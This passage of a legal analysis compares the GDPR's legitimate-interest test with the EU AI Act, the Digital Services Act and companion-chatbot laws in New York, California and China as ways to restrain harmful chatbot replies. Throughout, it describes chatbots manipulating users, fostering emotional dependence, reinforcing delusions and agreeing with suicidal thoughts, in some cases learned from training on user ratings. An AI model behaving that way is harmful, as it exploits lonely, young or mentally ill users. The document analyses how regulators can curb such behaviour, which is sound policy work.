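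So a court can use the GDPR to prohibit a kind of output, even from an American company. The order works because a judge can recognise an image of someone undressed. A prohibition on replies that deepen a user's dependence would be much harder to word, and it would be even harder to determine on which days the provider had broken it.

#### SOMI's action against Snap

Under Article 80, people can authorise a non-profit association to complain or sue for them, and member states may let associations act without that authorisation. SOMI, the foundation behind the article on children and chatbots, served a writ on three Snap companies on 5 June 2026. It is suing on behalf of everyone living in the Netherlands who has used Snapchat since 25 May 2018. Snapchat has 6.8 million monthly users there, about 1.3 million of them minors.

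SOMI's writ against Snap barely mentions My AI, which appears once in the official extract, *Uittreksel ex artikel 1018c lid 2 Rv* (2026), in a list of Snapchat's features. The article nevertheless presents the chatbot as part of SOMI's challenge and discusses what Snap owes a thirteen-year-old who treats it as a confidant. The claims concern addictive design, illegal activity on the platform and targeted advertising. SOMI wants the court to order age checks, an end to features such as endless scrolling, and a halt to targeted advertising until Snap has a valid legal basis for it. None of these orders would change My AI's replies.

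SOMI argues that neither legitimate interest nor the two other legal bases Snap claims can justify targeted advertising. It also argues that the addictive design breaches the fairness principle, among many other rules. A court that accepted the fairness argument might be open to applying it to a chatbot tuned for longer conversations.

SOMI claims between €500 and €1,000 per person for non-material harm. Even at €500, the current 6.8 million users would be owed €3.4 billion, whereas a fine of 4% of Snap's 2025 turnover, the GDPR maximum, would be about $240 million. Collective damages could therefore put far more pressure on a provider than any fine, although the court may well award less or nothing.

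Lawsuits can also bring out evidence. A second Dutch foundation announced a mass claim against Snap in September 2026. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), the foundation cites internal emails, released in an American case, that describe Snapchat's streaks as "unintentionally addictive" and "fairly unhealthy". A streak counts the consecutive days on which two users have sent each other pictures. Similar emails about tuning a companion chatbot would help show what the provider's interest was and what it knew about the risk.

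SOMI may have to wait for a decision on the GDPR part of its case against Snap. Its action covers Dutch residents automatically unless they opt out, and a Rotterdam court hearing a case against Amazon has asked the CJEU whether Article 80 allows this. The law firm CMS reports that a Dutch appeal court has paused the GDPR claims in a similar action against TikTok until the CJEU answers, but let the other claims go ahead. If the Amsterdam court does the same with Snap, it will consider endless scrolling under the Digital Services Act well before it considers whether Snap had a legitimate interest.

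## How rules written for AI systems compare

The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, and the laws on companion chatbots in China and some American states, apply whether or not a service misuses personal data. A Dutch court may judge Snapchat's endless scrolling under the Digital Services Act before it considers the GDPR. An authority that uses one of these laws can examine a harmful reply without showing that it came from the provider's use of someone's data, which is one of the hardest parts of the argument from the legitimate interest test. But some of these laws cover only the largest services, some require serious harm, and several have only just started to apply.

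### Manipulation and vulnerability in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices, and two of the bans could cover what a chatbot writes.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and if significant harm results or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires materially distorted behaviour and actual or reasonably likely significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the person's ability to decide was impaired.

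The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, include several chatbots among their examples. One is a companion app that imitates human emotion and makes its users emotionally dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. Another is a well-being chatbot that leads people to exercise without rest or water. The provider need not have intended any of this. The Commission notes that a system may learn to manipulate from its training data or from training on people's ratings of its replies.

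The AI Act's ban can cover harmful advice that the GDPR's balancing test struggles to restrain. The well-being chatbot's dangerous diet adds little weight in the balancing test because the chatbot would have given a stranger the same advice. That doesn't matter under the AI Act, so a weight-loss coach that regularly gave such advice could fall under the ban even if it stored no personal data. A general assistant that did so once probably would not, since the Commission does not usually count incidental false information as deception if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

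#### How serious the harm must be

The AI Act sets a higher threshold for harm than the balancing test does. According to the Commission's guidelines, the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", and an authority should consider their severity, duration and reversibility, how many people they affect and how vulnerable those people are. Suicide and self-harm clearly qualify, but a slight average increase in loneliness, of the size researchers measured in the month-long trials, would not. Under the balancing test, an authority can give some weight to a small harm that affects many people, though perhaps not enough to override the provider's interest.

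Dependence falls between these extremes. The companion app in the Commission's example is unlawful because it fosters addiction-like behaviour that may end in serious harm. But Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines list companion systems designed to increase engagement without manipulating users as unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper (2025) summarises as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works.

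An authority using Article 5(1)(a) against the provider in the worked example that tuned its chatbot for longer conversations would have to show that the tuning did more than make the chatbot appealing and that the dependence amounted to significant harm. It would probably need transcripts of behaviour such as making users feel guilty for leaving, and evidence of what happened to some of those users. For the balancing test, evidence that the tuning increased dependence might be enough.

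#### Who counts as vulnerable

The second ban leaves out lonely people, whom companion apps attract. The Commission considers that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it, although exploiting it could still breach the ban on manipulation. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so Article 5(1)(b) might protect the woman who believes that her neighbours are spying on her if she has a long-standing illness but not if this is her first crisis, whereas the balancing test does not distinguish between the two cases.

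The ban protects children because of their age. The Commission gives the example of a humanlike system that simulates emotional responses, encourages unhealthy attachment and distorts children's understanding of real relationships. It recommends a precautionary approach where harm to children is uncertain. This approach could make up for some of the missing evidence about teenagers, although an authority would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely.

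A provider can defend itself by showing that it could not have foreseen or controlled the harm. The guidelines give the example of a person who becomes depressed because of events in their life that the provider does not know about. Someone relying on the ban therefore has the same difficulty establishing cause as researchers do, since lonely people may use chatbots more. However, an authority needs only a plausible causal link and does not have to wait until somebody has been harmed.

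### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council added the ban through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act.

A provider breaches the ban if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make it without significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble to the amendments suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. So a provider may have to change how its model responds to a particular kind of request. No authority has yet required that under the legitimate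 interest test.

Legislators acted quickly after Grok's images of undressed women caused an outcry in January. The Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their services. The Amsterdam court had used the GDPR to prohibit the images eight months earlier, but its order bound only the companies in that case.

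A similar rule could cover some harmful conversations. A provider without adequate safeguards might be in breach if its chatbot foreseeably and reproducibly encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves. An authority could check this with scripted conversations, much as OpenAI has done with its own models. Such a rule would be harder to write for delusions or dependence, because even the clinicians who worked with OpenAI often disagreed about which replies were acceptable.

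The existing ban does little for users of companion chatbots. It covers images, video, audio and "similar material", which almost certainly excludes written conversations. It would protect the teacher when her former pupil asked for a sexualised photograph of her, but not when the chatbot claimed she had been convicted of fraud.

### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) presents the duty as a way to reduce deception. The duty applies to small companion apps as well as to ChatGPT, and authorities can easily check compliance. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

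The disclosure duty would help someone whom a chatbot had fooled into thinking it was human, so disclosure can count as a safeguard against deception. But it does little about attachment, because people can depend on a chatbot they know to be a machine, as some participants in the MIT trial did. The Commission accepts in its guidelines on the bans that people may be unable to resist a manipulative technique even when they are aware of it.

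### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are often built into other companies' products. If a model is capable enough that it may pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, its provider must assess and reduce them. The Commission counts harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission explains that the Office still prefers to discuss compliance with the provider first, and uses these powers when discussion is not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide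 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That percentage is half the DSA's maximum.

Only this route lets an authority order changes to an underlying model directly, and so improve every app built on it. But a company that only rents a model does not have these duties. If such a company instructs a safe model to act as a jealous partner, the AI Office would have little reason to complain to the model's provider.

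### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 amendments delayed some rules and brought in others, so the AI Act now applies in stages that are easy to confuse.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | Since February 2025, with fines possible since August 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 |
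| Duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on nudification systems | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Rules for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if built into regulated products |

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules matters less for ordinary companion chatbots because they are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes areas such as recruitment and credit scoring.

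The AI Office enforces the bans and the disclosure duty against companies that run a chatbot on their own model, such as OpenAI. It also covers AI built into very large platforms, which would include Snapchat's My AI. National authorities supervise the rest, including companion apps that use an unrelated company's model. The Commission warns that enforcement depends on member states designating these authorities and giving them enough resources.

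The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, published in early 2026, reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans a year after they took effect. It called enforcement fragmented. In Ireland, for example, a bill would divide responsibility for enforcing the bans among several bodies, including the central bank, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

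### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess and take measures against the serious risks their services create, including risks to children and to users' physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors check this work every year.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The company has until the end of December to comply. From then on, it must also assess the risks of any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks the act lists before launching it. A new kind of memory could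 be one such feature.

OpenAI will also have to publish reports on its risk assessment and audit, though it may leave out confidential parts. This is a clear advantage over the GDPR, because companies rarely publish the impact assessments they do under it. Outside researchers can apply for access to OpenAI's data to study these risks, and might learn the original failure rates in crisis conversations. OpenAI published its improvements without those rates.

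#### Whether the duties cover conversation

ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people experience ChatGPT as conversation, which does not necessarily involve searching the web. The Commission does not appear to have treated the two functions separately. A narrow reading has a precedent, since Snapchat's designation covers its social network but not its messaging service.

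Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the conversations in the risk assessment, because the DSA also requires a provider to assess its service's "related systems". If that argument fails, OpenAI could assess the risks of its search results and leave out conversations in which users discuss suicide. The Commission has investigative powers over related systems, so it can at least investigate whether they include the conversations.

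#### Enforcement and speed

The Commission has already used the DSA against addictive design. In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings on the design of Instagram and Facebook, and the broadcaster DW reports that the EU told TikTok to change its addictive design or risk a ban. Both cases concern how a service keeps people using it, though neither involves a chatbot. The same reasoning could apply to a model tuned for longer conversations, regardless of whose data the provider used to tune it.

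DSA enforcement is slow, however. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu on 31 May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. At the same pace, a case against ChatGPT would end in August 2028. The DSA sets no deadline for concluding proceedings. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok began on 26 January 2026.

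The threshold also excludes small companies. The hypothetical companion chatbot in the worked example has 500,000 weekly users, so the duties on mental well-being would not apply to it, no matter how many of its users were in crisis.

### How the DSA and the GDPR fit together

The two acts apply together, and a company can comply with one and still breach the other. In its final guidelines on the subject, adopted on 17 September 2026, the EDPB concludes that if a very large service identifies systemic risks, the GDPR is likely to require an impact assessment as well.

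If OpenAI identifies harm to ChatGPT users' mental well-being as a systemic risk, the Irish data protection authority can ask for an impact assessment covering the same risk. That assessment would also cover ChatGPT's replies, which the balancing test normally does not. OpenAI would find it awkward to tell the Commission that the risk was serious and the Irish authority that it was low.

The EDPB adds that data minimisation and data protection by design may help reduce systemic risks. A provider could, for example, let memories of a user's crisis expire and count this towards compliance with both the GDPR and the DSA. The EDPB also accepts that an online platform's duty to protect minors under the DSA can be its legal basis for processing personal data, where the processing is necessary and proportionate. The platform would then rely on a legal obligation and would not need to pass a balancing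 test for that processing.

When one authority's case touches on the other's law, the EDPB expects the two to consult each other. This should prevent contradictory orders, but it can also cause delay, and an authority may hold back because a company can't normally be punished twice for the same offence. Under the 2026 amendments, authorities also need the company's agreement to use information they obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or the reverse.

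### Companion chatbot laws outside the EU

Legislators in the United States and China have gone further than the EU in writing rules for companion chatbots as such.

#### New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It bars companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not talking to a human, though they need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

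The law defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Because a system must do all three to qualify, a company that removed the memory feature could argue that the law, including the duty to respond to a suicidal user, no longer applied to its chatbot.

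California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must tell them that it is AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

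A law like this sets a duty for the moment when a bad reply is most dangerous, without any discussion of legal bases. But neither state specifies how often the protocol has to work. A company whose chatbot did as badly as the earlier GPT-5 in OpenAI's suicide tests could still have a protocol.

The three-hour reminder that a chatbot is not human is a weak measure. Many users talk to a chatbot several times a day for much less than three hours at a time, and most of them already know it is not human. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted rewards that encourage excessive use, but the legislature removed this provision. Neither law specifically protects a user whose delusions a chatbot reinforces unless she also mentions suicide or self-harm.

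It is too early to measure the results of these rules. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that the operator detects crises well or that many of its users are in crisis.

#### Other American states

Illinois has prohibited AI from conducting therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Utah requires chatbots that offer mental health support to disclose that they are AI, and restricts companies from selling or sharing what users tell them. That restriction is close to data protection law and, like the GDPR, can be effective without improving the chatbot's answers.

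Texas prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI systems intended to encourage self-harm. The intent requirement makes this much narrower than the EU ban on manipulation, since companies rarely intend their chatbots to do this. A chatbot that learned to agree with everything, including a user's suicidal thoughts, would probably fall outside the Texas law.

#### China

China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft described providers' duties in more detail than any of the other texts. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave the conversation. If a user explicitly said they were going to kill themselves, a human had to take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers could not design services with the goal of replacing people's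 social relationships or inducing dependence, and children needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companions.

The draft also barred providers from training models on users' conversations without separate consent, unless another law allowed it. The regulator restricted data use alongside its rules on behaviour, rather than relying on one to achieve the other. In Europe, the Belgian authority accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for training on ordinary chats.

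A European legislator would have to consider the drawbacks of these rules. A service can only call in a human if it monitors private conversations closely, which in the EU would mean processing health data and finding an exception under Article 9. The Chinese draft also banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the same monitoring would serve political control.

### The routes side by side

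The table compares the legitimate interest test with four of the alternatives. It leaves out the disclosure duty and the nudification ban, because neither restrains ordinary conversations.

| | Legitimate interest test (GDPR) | Manipulation and vulnerability bans (AI Act) | Duties for the most capable models (AI Act) | Risk duties for very large services (DSA) | New York and California laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
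| Trigger | Provider relies on legitimate interest | System manipulates people or exploits age, disability or social situation | Model may pose systemic risks | At least 45 million monthly EU users and designation | Company offers a companion chatbot |
| Personal data needed? | Yes | No | No | No | No, but New York's definition requires memory |
| Who must prove what | Provider: that users' interests do not override its own | Authority: technique, distorted behaviour and a plausible link to harm | Provider must assess risks; Commission must show a breach | Provider must assess risks and pay for audits; Commission must show a breach | State or injured user: that the company broke a duty |
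| Threshold of harm | No fixed minimum | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely | Large-scale harm | Serious effects on well-being, or risks to children | None for the duties; an injury for a Californian lawsuit |
| Remedy | Order to comply, limit or ban on processing, erasure | End to the practice, withdrawal of the system | Order to reduce risks, withdrawal of the model | Changes to the service | Injunction; damages in California |
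| Maximum penalty | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 6% of turnover | $15,000 a day in New York; $1,000 per violation or actual losses in California |
| Speed | Emergency blocks are quick; the fines on Luka and OpenAI took about two years | Untested | Discussions first, with no fixed end | About two years from designation to fine for Temu | Duties apply at once; lawsuits take longer |
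| Enforcement so far | Blocks, fines and reprimands, but no finding that harmful replies tipped the balance | None announced by early 2026 | Compliance discussions | Fines on X, Temu and AliExpress; ChatGPT's duties not yet in force | First Californian reports due in July 2027 |

Comparing the maximum fines in the two laws is misleading for small companies. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the limit for a small or medium-sized firm is a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The GDPR applies the higher of the two to every company. A companion app with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000 under the AI Act for manipulating its users, but up to €20 million under the GDPR for processing their data unlawfully. No authority would fine such a firm €20 million, because GDPR fines must be proportionate, but the AI Act leaves much less room for a fine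 that hurts.

### The case for data protection law

The GDPR applies to a companion app from its first user. The DSA's duties on mental well-being would not apply until the app had 45 million users, and the AI Act's systemic-risk duties would apply only if the company built its own model that posed systemic risk. Many apps designed for intimacy are small, and their users may be at greater risk than people who ask ChatGPT to correct an email, so a law that applies only above a certain size would miss much of the harm.

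The GDPR also places the burden of proof on the provider. Under the AI Act, an authority that suspects a companion app of manipulating its users has to link a technique to a change in behaviour and that change to a serious harm. Under the GDPR, it can begin by asking for the company's balancing test, and a company that never carried one out will have difficulty showing that it complied.

Data protection authorities have also acted against chatbots. The Italian authority blocked Replika two years before the AI Act's first bans applied. The law is also reasonably settled, since the Council's draft amendments keep the ordinary balancing test for AI, a choice Barczentewicz (2026) criticises in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*.

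### The case for dedicated rules

The usual ways to avoid the balancing test, such as asking users to consent to data processing, do not exempt a provider from the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Likewise, a company in New York cannot avoid having a crisis protocol by rewriting its privacy notice.

Rules written for AI systems can also cover a model that someone downloads and runs at home, where the GDPR does not apply to the conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that, under the AI Act, a company places a system on the market whether it offers the system as a download or as an online service. The Act exempts the private user but still covers the company that supplied a manipulative companion chatbot.

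The chatbot's behaviour is also a better starting point for an investigation. Under the GDPR, authorities have usually found some other breach before they examined the chatbot's replies. An official enforcing a crisis protocol would begin by sending the chatbot a message about suicide. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that companion AI needs its own theory of harm because companies can exploit intimate relationships. The GDPR's balancing test covers every kind of data use and has no such theory, so each authority would have to supply one.

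The argument for dedicated rules is, for now, largely about what they could do. The EU has no specific duty on how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal user, and the American laws do not cover slow dependence or delusions. The bans on manipulation target the right behaviour, but nobody has yet tested in court how much a companion app may do to keep its users attached.

### Using the routes together

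An authority can apply the AI Act and the GDPR together, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. A practice that the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the GDPR for lack of a legal basis. A finding of unlawful manipulation under the AI Act would also count against a provider at the first step of the legitimate interest test. But that finding would require proof of significant harm, so using both laws helps most in the worst cases.

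For lesser harms, the GDPR can supply evidence needed under the other laws. An impact assessment that mentions dependence is good evidence that the provider could foresee it, and foreseeability helps determine whether a company is responsible under the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, compliance with other relevant laws is also a sign that a practice is not manipulative. A provider with a careful balancing test and working safeguards would therefore be safer under both acts than one that had skipped them, which would have little evidence to show either authority.

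Ireland could make this easier by adopting the bill that would make its data protection authority responsible for enforcing some of the AI Act's bans. Depending on which bans the authority received, the same officials might examine an app's memory feature under the GDPR and its conversations under the AI Act. They would then not have to treat every harmful reply as a question about data.
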